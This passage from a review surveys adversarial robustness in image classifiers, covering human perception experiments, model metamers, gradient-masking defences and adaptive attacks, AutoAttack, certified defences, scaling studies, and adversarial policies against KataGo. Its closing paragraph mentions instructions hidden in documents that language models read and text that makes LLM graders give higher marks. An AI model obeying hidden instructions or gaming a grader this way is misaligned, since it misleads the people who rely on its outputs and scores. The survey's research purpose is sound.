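Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested whether adversarial training always reduces the number of features. They trained sparse autoencoders on a layer's activations and calculated the share pᵢ of the total activity that belonged to each candidate feature. The effective number of features is then

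F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one of them accounts for 97% of the activity and the others for 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of units gives the group's measure of superposition. In toy models with known features, this measure correlated with the correct values at 0.94.

Adversarial training raised the effective number of features in some networks and lowered it in others. In networks that distinguished only two classes of handwritten digits or clothing, the number rose to as much as twice its original value. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%. Single-layer networks with 8 units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained features even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost features and later ones gained many. Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity gains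 features that help it resist attacks, while one without spare capacity must lose some.

These results contradict the simple claim that robustness requires less superposition, at least if F measures superposition well. But F counts how many features share the activity, not how much their directions overlap. A network that uses more features could still be more robust if their arrangement let an attacker combine fewer of them, and Gorton and Lewis found that arrangement matters even in toy models. Their results for ResNet-18 may also be compatible with those of Bereska and colleagues. Gorton and Lewis used ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes make it a much harder task than CIFAR-10, and on Bereska's account, networks of limited size should lose features on hard tasks. To test whether the results are compatible, researchers would have to apply both measures to the same networks.

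## Experiments that compare networks with people

Human vision is the main reason to think that a less fragile representation is possible, but for years researchers assumed without testing that people were immune to adversarial examples. If people respond even slightly to the same perturbations, then human perception is sensitive to at least some of the patterns that networks use.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested the assumption that the human brain resists these attacks, and saw a practical reason to do so. If the brain does resist them, resistance is possible, and engineers might learn how to build it into a system. If it doesn't, they should perhaps put less effort into making networks robust and more into designing systems that stay secure when a network makes a mistake.

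A test on people needs a correct answer that doesn't depend on what the participants say. Elsayed and colleagues used the label people give the unaltered photograph, and kept the changes small enough that a viewer with unlimited time would generally still give that label.

### Brief glimpses of altered photographs

Elsayed and colleagues could not compute gradients through a human brain, so they made perturbations against neural networks and relied on the effects transferring to people. They made each perturbation against ten ImageNet networks at once, expecting that one that fooled all ten would be more likely to affect people too. They also gave each network a first layer that blurs the parts of the image away from its centre, as the eye does. The perturbations changed colour values by up to 32 of 255 levels, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10, and were visible as noise.

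The 38 participants saw each picture for about 65 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns that interrupts visual processing. They then pressed one of two buttons to classify the picture, for example as "cat" or "dog". With so little time, people make mistakes even on clean photographs, so a small effect on accuracy can be measured. The short exposure also limits feedback from later to earlier stages of the visual system, a kind of feedback the ten networks don't have.

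Any noise could lower accuracy by degrading the picture, so as a control the group turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. This keeps the amount and texture of the noise but breaks its alignment with the picture. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two further networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the aligned ones succeeded 57% to 89% of the time. People also made more mistakes with the aligned version. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the same data and puts the average difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. Only 22 of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs were less accurate with the aligned perturbation than with the flipped one.

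In another condition, both answers were wrong. For example, participants might see an aeroplane that the group had perturbed towards "dog", by up to 40 levels, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the target class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes. Lower image quality can't explain this, because noise that only hides the aeroplane gives no reason to prefer "dog" to "cat". The preference was statistically significant only among the faster responses.

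These results show that the perturbations influence people who see an image briefly, but not why they rarely fool people who have more time. Feedback within the visual system may correct the error, or people may be just as vulnerable to other perturbations that nobody can find by attacking networks without feedback. The size of the effect is also in doubt, because the large perturbations may have covered up some of the details that distinguish cats from dogs. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time to sort the images, the error rate was still 13.5% with aligned perturbations and 8.9% in the control condition.

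### Guessing a network's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people can predict a network's mistakes. Many of their pictures were "fooling images", abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. These are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, because they have no correct label to preserve. The other pictures included altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-generated objects with altered surfaces.

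In Zhou and Firestone's first experiment, participants saw 48 fooling images, each with the label chosen by the classifier AlexNet and a random label from another image. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a harder version, participants chose from all 48 labels for every image, and 88% of them still matched AlexNet more often than chance would predict. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines classify even these images.

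Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that the 88% figure is a share of participants, not of answers. With 48 images and 48 labels, random guessing produces one match on average, so Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network. They also counted half of the participants with exactly one match. By this method, about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing with the network. The average participant matched AlexNet on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% for guessing. None of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels matched AlexNet on half of the images.

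Much of the agreement came from a few images that look like their label, such as one that plainly shows a chain-link fence. On 21 of the 48 images, agreement was no better than chance. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that for many of the others, participants had ruled out unsuitable labels by colour or rough outline. They tested this on ten images by replacing the random alternatives with labels that fit the picture as well as the network's label did. For example, a glowing orange curve that the network labelled a volcano came with the alternatives "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement was 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% in a second group that saw random alternatives.

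They also generated their own noise-like fooling images for two ImageNet classifiers, and people did no better than chance on any of them. Finally, they selected 20 images that at least nine of ten networks classified the same way. When the alternative labels were well chosen, people picked the networks' label less often than they would have by guessing.

The researchers picked the competing labels by hand to make the task hard, and this alone could push agreement below chance. But the networks chose their labels with high confidence even though they had the same alternatives and hundreds of others. The features in these images are enough for a network to identify a single class but only help a person narrow the choice.

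Zhou and Firestone had suggested that part of this difference arises because a person can say that a pattern looks like a bagel without believing that it is one, but a classifier has to pick a label from its list. This is a good defence of networks that label abstract patterns, but not of those that label an altered photograph of a panda "gibbon", because "panda" is on the list. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in that picture, and thought the reason might be the eye's limited resolution rather than how people recognise objects. The dispute over fooling images therefore left open how people respond to small changes in ordinary photographs.

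### Small perturbations and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues tested people with perturbations that changed each pixel by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 of 255 levels, a range that includes the limits typical of research on networks. People normally answer according to the object they see, which hides any effect of a faint perturbation. The group therefore showed two altered copies of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like a cat, for example. Because both copies showed the same object, only the perturbations could make one look more like a cat than the other.

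The table describes three versions of the experiment, using "cat" as the example. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for how far people's choices exceeded 50% in the direction the networks predicted, across all four budgets.

| Original photograph | First copy | Second copy | Participants | Bias, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | Perturbed to be more cat-like | Perturbed to be less cat-like | 389 | 3 to 5 |
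| Another object | Perturbed towards "cat" | Same perturbation, mirrored left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 |
| Another object | Perturbed towards "cat" | Perturbed towards a third class, such as "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 |

Each version has a weakness that another avoids. In the first, the perturbations might simply sharpen one cat and blur the other. The mirrored perturbation in the second has the same strength and texture as the original, but it may be less noticeable on the photograph, so people might have picked the more distorted copy. In the third, the group showed the same pair but sometimes asked for the more cat-like copy and sometimes for the more truck-like one. People's choices changed with the question, which a general preference for sharper or noisier pictures can't explain. But the question in this version is odd, and someone asked which of two pictures of an omelette looks more like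 a cat may not know what it means.

The bias grew with the budget, but it was statistically reliable even at 2 levels. Such a small difference was detectable because each participant made 96 choices. The effect did not seem to come from a few unusual pictures. When people classified altered images one at a time, they made few mistakes even at 16 levels.

### How a shared bias fits with a large gap in robustness

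In the third version of the experiment, with a budget of 2, people slightly preferred the copy that the attack favoured, choosing it 52% of the time. A network that the group had not used to make the perturbations chose it far more often, 85.3% of the time.

A simple model shows why a perturbation can influence both networks and people but cause only networks to misclassify photographs. Suppose that a picture of a dog contributes 10 units of evidence for "dog", and that a perturbation adds 15 units of evidence for "cat" in a network but only 0.5 in a person. The network's answer changes to "cat", while the person still sees a dog. When the person compares two copies of the same photograph, the 10 units cancel out. The remaining half unit can then change the choice in a few cases out of a hundred, so the comparison can detect an influence that almost never changes what people see.

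The two percentages also give a rough estimate of how much more sensitive the network was than the participants. If each choice depends on the perturbation's effect plus normally distributed random variation, a rate of 52% corresponds to an effect of about 0.05 standard deviations and a rate of 85.3% to about 1.05, so the network was about 20 times as sensitive. This probably overstates the difference somewhat, because participants who weren't paying attention chose at random, which moved the human rate closer to 50%.

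These results weaken the claim that networks rely on patterns people cannot perceive. They fit better with a version of Ilyas and colleagues' account in which people also register some of the fragile patterns but give them very little weight. Springer and colleagues reached a similar view from training experiments, which suggested that some fragile patterns belong to the visible parts of objects. If so, the fault in a network's representation lies partly in how much weight it gives patterns, not only in which patterns it encodes.

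However, this conclusion applies only to some perturbations. Veerabadran and colleagues designed theirs to fool six networks at once, even when the picture was rotated, shifted or resized, which selects patterns that many networks share. Their results provide no evidence about the bugs that Nakkiran and Crawford's group found in single networks, and there is little reason to expect those bugs to affect people.

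Researchers don't know why people give these patterns so little weight. Veerabadran and colleagues list four differences between people and networks that may matter. People learn from much richer experience than a set of labelled photographs, they use vision for many tasks besides naming objects, they represent scenes as separate objects in three dimensions, and their visual system has many feedback connections. For each, they cite experiments in which making networks more like people in that respect made the networks more robust.

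### Perturbations made with adversarially trained networks

Most of the perturbations in these experiments came from ordinary networks. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared them with perturbations made by attacking adversarially trained networks. The study used four versions of the classifier ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at different perturbation budgets. The 119 participants saw each altered photograph for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine categories, such as dog, frog or insect.

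When perturbations were limited to a Euclidean length of 30, those from the ordinary network hardly affected people. With perturbations from a network trained against changes of length 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending the photograph with a real picture from the target category, within the same limit, had no such effect. The attack worked about as well on photographs from the internet (55%) as on those from the original dataset.

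A budget of 30 is large by the standards of research on networks. The images have 150,528 colour values, and changing each by 8/255 gives a total change of length only about 12. A change of length 30, spread evenly, alters each value by about 20 of 255 levels. Still, two unrelated ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random noise of length 30 doesn't stop people from recognising objects, so for people, as for networks, the direction of a change matters far more than its size.

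Gaziv and colleagues describe these changes as "wormholes" that lead from one perceived category to another, and argue that human vision is much less stable than researchers had assumed. But if most people see a bird in an altered picture of a dog, "dog" is hard to defend as the correct label. By the usual definition, such an image is not an adversarial example, and a network that kept calling it a dog would be making a mistake. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people can be fooled. It is also consistent with the view that people resist imperceptible changes, since anyone who reports a different animal has perceived the change.

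The result is much better evidence about the networks. To change an adversarially trained network's answer, the attack had to alter the image in a way that people also recognise as the new category. An ordinary network's answer changes well before people see the new category. Adversarial training therefore makes a network depend more on features that people use. The match isn't complete, because the alteration had to be about twice as large to shift people's answers as often as those of a second network with the same training.

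Viewing time, which ranged from 100 to 800 milliseconds, made little difference in Gaziv's experiment, whereas people seemed less affected by the perturbations of Elsayed and colleagues when they looked longer. This difference makes sense if Gaziv's perturbations change what the picture shows, because a longer look can correct a mistaken first impression only if the picture still shows the original object.

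*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) used existing scans of human brain regions that respond mainly to faces, bodies or scenes. It found that models built on adversarially trained networks respond to small targeted changes along directions that resemble the brain's, while models built on ordinary networks don't. How the brain regions themselves respond to such changes is still unknown.

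### Inputs that look the same only to the network

The reverse of an adversarial example is an input that produces the same activations as a photograph but looks different to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) call such inputs model metamers in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. The name comes from colour research, where metamers are physically different mixtures of light that people can't tell apart.

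To make a metamer, the group recorded the activations that a photograph produces at one stage of a network. They then changed the pixels of a random-noise image step by step until it produced nearly the same activations at that stage. In a network that passes information only forwards, the later stages and the label then match as well. If the network ignores only differences that people also ignore when they name an object, people should be able to name the object in the metamer.

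About 20 people took part in each experiment and sorted the images into 16 categories. Metamers made from early stages resembled the original photographs, and people recognised them. People recognised fewer metamers from later stages, and for ten ordinarily trained networks their accuracy was close to chance by the last stage. Many of the late metamers looked like noise, although the networks classified them as reliably as they classified the photographs. The results were similar for networks trained without labels and for two networks that recognise spoken words, whose late metamers sounded like noise to people.

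Discarding details that matter is a different failure from overreacting to small changes that don't, and a network can do both. Salvatore and colleagues found images of noise in their networks' perceptual manifolds, which is a sign that the networks discard details that matter. Metamers are stronger evidence, because they match all of a network's activations at a stage and not just its label. By the late stages, the activations no longer contain the information a person would need to tell a picture of a dog from a particular pattern of noise. This may do no harm in ordinary use, because such patterns don't occur in photographs.

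Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable in every visual network the group tested, while training with random noise of the same size didn't. Even after adversarial training, people couldn't recognise all of the late metamers. The improvement doesn't seem to come from robustness itself. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers. The group also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. The version that filtered out fine detail before reducing the resolution of its activations had much more recognisable metamers than the version that began with a fixed stage modelled on the first visual area of the brain.

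Other networks also usually failed to recognise a network's late metamers, and they generally did best on the metamers that people recognised best. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network. Each person's vision might likewise ignore things that other people's vision does not, but nobody can test this without access to the activity of that person's brain. Feather and colleagues think that such idiosyncrasies are at least not inevitable, since changes in training and design reduced them in networks.

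### Texture and shape

People recognise objects mainly by shape, while standard ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture. This difference could explain part of the mismatch, since a faint pattern can imitate fur more easily than it can change an outline. Feather and colleagues tested this with networks trained on stylised images, which keep objects' shapes but not their normal textures. Such training makes networks rely more on shape, but it didn't make their metamers easier for people to recognise.

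Veerabadran and colleagues found modest evidence that shape matters for small perturbations. They used convolutional networks and vision transformers to alter the same photographs towards the same class, then asked 396 people which copy looked more like that class. People chose the transformers' version 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. On a standard test, the transformers relied on shape slightly more than the convolutional networks did (46.9% of cases compared with 41.7%), and their perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely. But when the group measured separately how strongly each kind of perturbation biased people, the rates were 52.5% and 51.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

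Not all image classifiers still rely on texture. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, cite 2024 work in which classifiers built from text-to-image generators relied on shape about as much as people do and made errors similar to theirs. A preference for texture therefore results from how a network learns, and correcting it does not by itself make the network's perception human-like.

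### Images on which robust networks disagree

Gaziv and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks share many features with people. Reznik and colleagues tested whether these networks' category boundaries also match people's. They used controversial stimuli, which are images designed to get different answers from two models. Comparing those answers with people's shows which model is closer to human judgment.

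The group took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers. For each pair of networks, they searched for images that one network confidently assigned to one class, such as "lion", and the other to a different class, such as "race car". They adjusted the inputs of an image generator trained on ImageNet, rather than changing pixels directly, so that the results would contain object-like forms instead of noise. They made 1,008 images this way, and ten people judged each one. Each of the sixty participants saw 168 images, chose between the two labels without a time limit, and reported how certain they were.

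| Basis for predicting a participant's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Each of the four networks, on images designed to divide it from another | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The same four networks, on images designed to divide two others | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 further robust networks, on all images | 67.3% on average |
| Another participant | 81.3% on average |
| Majority of the other nine participants, on each network's images | 85.0% to 86.8% |

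The four figures in the first row average 50% by design, so they are not as bad as they look. On every image, the two networks being compared give opposite answers to a question with two options, so exactly one of them matches the participant's choice. The average for any pair is therefore 50%. One network could still have scored much higher than the others. In a simulation where people's choices followed one network's predictions, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%. The meaningful result is that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others, even on images where all ten participants agreed.

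The 17 additional networks are a fairer test because the group had not used them to make or select the images. Each scored above chance, between 60.7% and 73.2%, but on average the networks agreed with a participant 14 percentage points less often than another participant did. The networks also agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, so they don't share a single non-human way of dividing up these images. The more robust of the 17 were no closer to people, although all of them came from the top of the same ranking and the comparison covers only a limited range of robustness.

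The choice of images still puts the networks at some disadvantage. Reznik and colleagues selected pictures that strong robust classifiers disagree about, which are probably difficult for similar classifiers too, but selected none because people disagree about them. The gap would presumably be smaller on ordinary photographs. The experiment also included no ordinarily trained networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training narrows the gap. An earlier study that Reznik and colleagues cite, which used handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, suggests that it does, since people mostly sided with the robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one.

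The two sets of findings are compatible because adversarial training had trained these networks only to keep their answers stable when each colour value in a training photograph changes by up to 4/255. The generated images did not have to stay that close to any photograph, and the training objective does not directly specify where the boundaries between classes should lie for images farther away. A network could resist every attack within the 4/255 limit and still label a picture a race car when ten out of ten people see a lion.

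## The record of defences and attacks

All the robust networks in these experiments got their robustness from adversarial training. Researchers have proposed many other defences, and have written more than 3,000 papers on the subject, according to RobustBench, the public ranking of robust classifiers. Most of these defences withstood the attacks their inventors tried but later failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

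### Defences that hide the gradient

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It takes many small gradient steps and moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. PGD works only if the gradient points towards errors, so a defence can stop it either by removing the errors within the budget or by leaving them in place and making the gradient useless. The measured robust accuracy is high in both cases.

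Suppose a two-class network scores the correct class 5 points higher than the other, which gives that class a probability of 99.3%. Multiplying all scores by 10 changes no image's label, so the network has the same adversarial examples as before. But the probability of the correct class now differs from 1 by only about 2 × 10⁻²², which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the usual loss is proportional to that difference, so it becomes zero too, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 model with this problem. Its gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and dividing the scores by a constant made the same attack much more effective.

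*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on hidden gradients. Some processed the image with an operation that has no usable derivative, some made random choices, and others used computations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded. When computing gradients, the researchers replaced the operations that had no usable derivative with smooth approximations, averaged over the random choices, and rewrote the long computations. Their attacks reduced accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven defences, and to 55% for the other.

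The two defences that didn't hide gradients both used adversarial training. One kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, and the other kept 15% at about half that budget.

Athalye and colleagues also describe warning signs of a hidden gradient. An attack with many steps should do better than one with a single step, and an attacker who knows the network should do at least as well as one who doesn't. If either result is reversed, the stronger attack has probably got stuck. With no limit on the size of the change, an attacker can replace the whole picture, so the success rate should reach 100%. When the change is limited, random guesses within that limit shouldn't find errors that a gradient attack misses.

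### Why testing with adaptive attacks was not enough

Researchers responded by testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then selected thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and defeated all of them, although almost all had come with adaptive tests. Most added no robustness. The inventors of twelve defences accepted that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply.

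The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones the inventors had tried. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Another was to maximise a quantity that could be large while the label was still correct, so even a perfect search might not find an error. Some inventors had combined their defence with adversarial training, and the result was often less robust than adversarial training alone. If the attack used in training rarely finds errors, the network doesn't learn to resist stronger attacks.

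One of the thirteen defences keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations are kept, so the output jumps and the gradient is little help in predicting the output for a slightly different image. Tramèr and colleagues sometimes had more success attacking functions like this with black-box methods, which use only the network's outputs.

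They chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't a failure rate for the whole field. But all thirteen had passed expert review, and the group reported every defence it had initially selected. Proposing a defence is harder than attacking one, because the defender has to show that no attack works, and a single successful attack disproves that.

### A standard test and a public ranking

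Tramèr's group concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, since each defence needs its own. Croce and Hein wanted a reliable minimum test that needed no manual tuning. Their AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that doesn't change when the model's scores are rescaled. The third looks for the smallest change to the input that crosses a class boundary. The fourth searches at random without gradients, so a defence can't stop it by hiding them.

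AutoAttack was run on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, but its organisers also accept results from adaptive attacks because they want to show the lowest accuracy anyone has measured for each model. They argue that a standard test is accurate for most models if they restrict which kinds of model can enter. This is a sensible compromise, although a designer could still tune a defence to do well against AutoAttack without making it more robust.

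*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best robust accuracy on RobustBench in July 2026 was 75.28% for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, with a clean accuracy of 93.6%, and 62.12% for ImageNet at 4/255, with a clean accuracy of 78.8%. In 2018, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in Athalye's study had a robust accuracy of 47%, under attacks that were probably weaker than AutoAttack.

Both of the leading entries add a filter to a network that has already had adversarial training. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) describes the filter, which uses the average of each group of activations over the training images. It replaces activations close to that average with the average itself, which blocks many small variations that an attacker could use. This makes part of the network's response flat, with a gradient of zero, so the attack in AutoAttack that doesn't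 use gradients is especially important for testing these entries.

No model in the ranking is newer than 2024. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may have stopped submitting models or moved on to other kinds of system.

### Defences with a proof

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within the budget can alter the network's answer for a particular image. The share of images that a network classifies correctly with such a proof is a lower bound on its robust accuracy, and no future attack can reduce that bound. Testing the network with attacks gives only an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

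One type of proof calculates the range of values that each unit can take when the image varies within the budget. These ranges usually widen from layer to layer and include combinations of values that can't occur, so the proof often fails for images that are in fact safe.

The other main approach, randomised smoothing, has the network classify many copies of the image, each with different random noise, and takes the most common answer. A small change to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap almost completely, so the shares of the vote can't change much. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the winning class receives at least a share p of the vote, no change with a Euclidean length below

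σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is again the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.25 and a share of 99%, the guaranteed length is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

A change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image is three times as long. Covering such changes with the same noise would require the network to give the winning answer on all but about two in a trillion noisy copies, which nobody could check by sampling. With σ = 1, 96% of copies would be enough, but the noise would be as large as the whole brightness range and would hide most of the picture. This explains why Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that certified defences couldn't yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when large changes were allowed. A proof also covers only the kind of change it was written for,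 so a guarantee about the length of a change gives little assurance about a rotated picture.

### How far more computation can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether adversarial training simply needs more computation. On CIFAR-10, the best clean accuracy was close to 100%, but the best robust accuracy was only 71%. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images, produced by image generators of varying quality, and fitted the results with a formula for the loss:

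L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, while E is the loss that would remain no matter how large both became. B and E depend on the quality of the artificial images.

The formula showed that the previous best network had been too large for its amount of training data. With the same computation, the group trained a network less than a third of its size and raised robust accuracy from 70.7% to 71.6%. Their largest network reached 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% clean accuracy. MeanSparse later raised the record for robust accuracy to 75.3% with a network of the same design.

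The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect artificial images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Their record network needed a little over 10²¹, so the estimate extrapolates the trend by a factor of several hundred million or more. Small errors in the formula could greatly change the result, and all the networks were of one type, trained in one way. The estimate is good evidence that scaling up this method is impractical, but it doesn't rule out a better method.

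### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

The predicted limit of 90% led Bartoldson's group to check whether the remaining images could be classified at all. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three members of the team classified the altered versions and got about 64% right on average. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.5%, close to the predicted limit.

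The group judged 727 of the altered images invalid because their labelled class was no longer recognisable. In 39% of these, the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else, and most of the people gave the same new label as the network. A budget of 8/255 is therefore too large to guarantee that the correct label stays the same, at least when the attack targets a robust network. Gaziv and colleagues likewise found that such attacks change what people see.

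The study doesn't establish that people have a robust accuracy of 90%. There were only three participants, they knew the purpose of the test, and the attacks targeted a network rather than them. They also misclassified more than a tenth of the same 2,629 images before any alteration. So roughly a third of their errors on the attacked versions would probably have occurred anyway, since the pictures are tiny and some are hard to recognise.

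Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%. The gap stays at about 17 points, so invalid images don't explain why networks do worse than people, though they are a reason not to expect a score of 100%.

### The cost in accuracy and computation

Papers on robust networks usually report clean and robust accuracy, but not how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. Bunzel collected that figure for the models on RobustBench. The table gives averages for all robust models, except for the loss of clean accuracy, which covers only models with an available result for exactly the same architecture under ordinary training. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

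| Images and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Loss of clean accuracy, percentage points | Robust accuracy of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 62.1% |

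The loss is larger for the harder task with 100 classes. These averages include many old models, but the newest ones also lose accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered photographs, about thirteen times the best ordinary classifier's 0.5%. Part of that difference comes from the architecture rather than from adversarial training.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Bunzel took the accuracies of ordinary networks from published work that used different training methods, and about a quarter of the robust CIFAR models had additional training data, which probably makes the loss look smaller than it is. Mixing the answers of a robust and an ordinary classifier can also recover some clean accuracy. One such system came within 4.3 points of the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, closer than any other robust model at the 8/255 budget.

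Adversarial training also takes much more computation, because every step of the attack requires its own gradient. Bartoldson's group calculated that a training step with the usual ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, cite a range of 3 to 30 times for the whole training run. Robust networks also need more data and parameters to reach their best results, which further increases the computation.

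Wang's group reduced the computation needed for adversarial training. They did most of the training on shrunken images with a one- or two-step attack, then finished with a short period on larger images with a three-step attack. In a test with a medium-sized network, halving the images' width and height cut the first stage's computation by three quarters. Robust accuracy fell by 2 points and clean accuracy by 2.5.

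### Whether larger and more capable systems escape the problem

These savings allowed Wang and colleagues to train a billion-parameter network on more than a billion images from the web. On ImageNet, it reached a robust accuracy of 71.0% and a clean accuracy of 83.9%. It used about 15 times as much computation as the previous best network, which had a robust accuracy of 59.6%. The new network isn't listed on RobustBench, but its robust accuracy is nine points higher than that of the leading ImageNet model there.

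Increasing network size improved robustness only when the amount of data also grew. With the original 1.3 million ImageNet images, the second-largest type of network in the study was no more robust than a smaller one (54.8% compared with 55.0%, on a somewhat weaker test). With ten times as many images, the larger network was more robust (60.5% compared with 58.3%). These results fit the theorems of Schmidt and colleagues on data and of Bubeck and Sellke on size, although neither predicts these particular numbers.

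Clean and robust accuracy rose together, so the conflict between them that Tsipras and colleagues proved for an artificial task doesn't prevent both from improving. Wang's group saw no sign of a plateau. But perturbations half the usual size for CIFAR-10 still caused errors on about 15% of the images that the group's best network classified correctly without them.

That network had adversarial training. Training at scale without it protects less. CLIP, which learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, classifies noise as a cat about as readily as a small classifier does. Bartoldson's group also showed GPT-4 the 2,629 images that had fooled their network. GPT-4 classified 44% correctly, 20 percentage points fewer than the people did, although nobody had designed the attacks for it. The people also classified the unaltered images, but GPT-4 did not, so it is unclear how much of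 its difficulty came from the attack and how much from the small size of the pictures. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may do better on images made to fool other networks without being any safer from attacks designed for the newer models themselves.

Go is a cleaner test of whether capability brings robustness, because the rules decide who has won, so the correct label is not in dispute, and the best programs are far stronger than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary to play against KataGo, a leading program whose network stayed fixed during the training. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It lost to human amateurs, but it could lead KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then failing to defend it from capture. Expert human players learned to use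 the same trick without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo's developers had added positions of this kind to its training, but a newly trained adversary beat the updated version in 91% of games. A version trained over repeated rounds against new adversaries still lost 81% of games to another one. When a vision transformer replaced KataGo's convolutional network, an adversary won 78% of games. The repairs worked against some of the known attacks, but most of the successful new ones were variations on the same strategy.

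The attacks on KataGo differ from adversarial examples in the strict sense because the adversary plays a whole game of legal moves instead of slightly altering an input. But they show that a system can be far stronger than its opponents on average and still have a weakness that a beginner could exploit. A human champion would probably stop falling for the trick after a few losses, whereas KataGo's network didn't learn during play. Much of the adversary's advantage came from unlimited practice against this fixed opponent.

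Language models are also vulnerable to deliberately chosen inputs, including instructions hidden in documents they read. Salvatore and colleagues suspect the cause is similar to the one they propose for images, since the right string of gibberish can probably make a language model give almost any continuation a high probability. They cite Yamamura and Ganguli (2024) on text that makes language models used as graders give higher marks.

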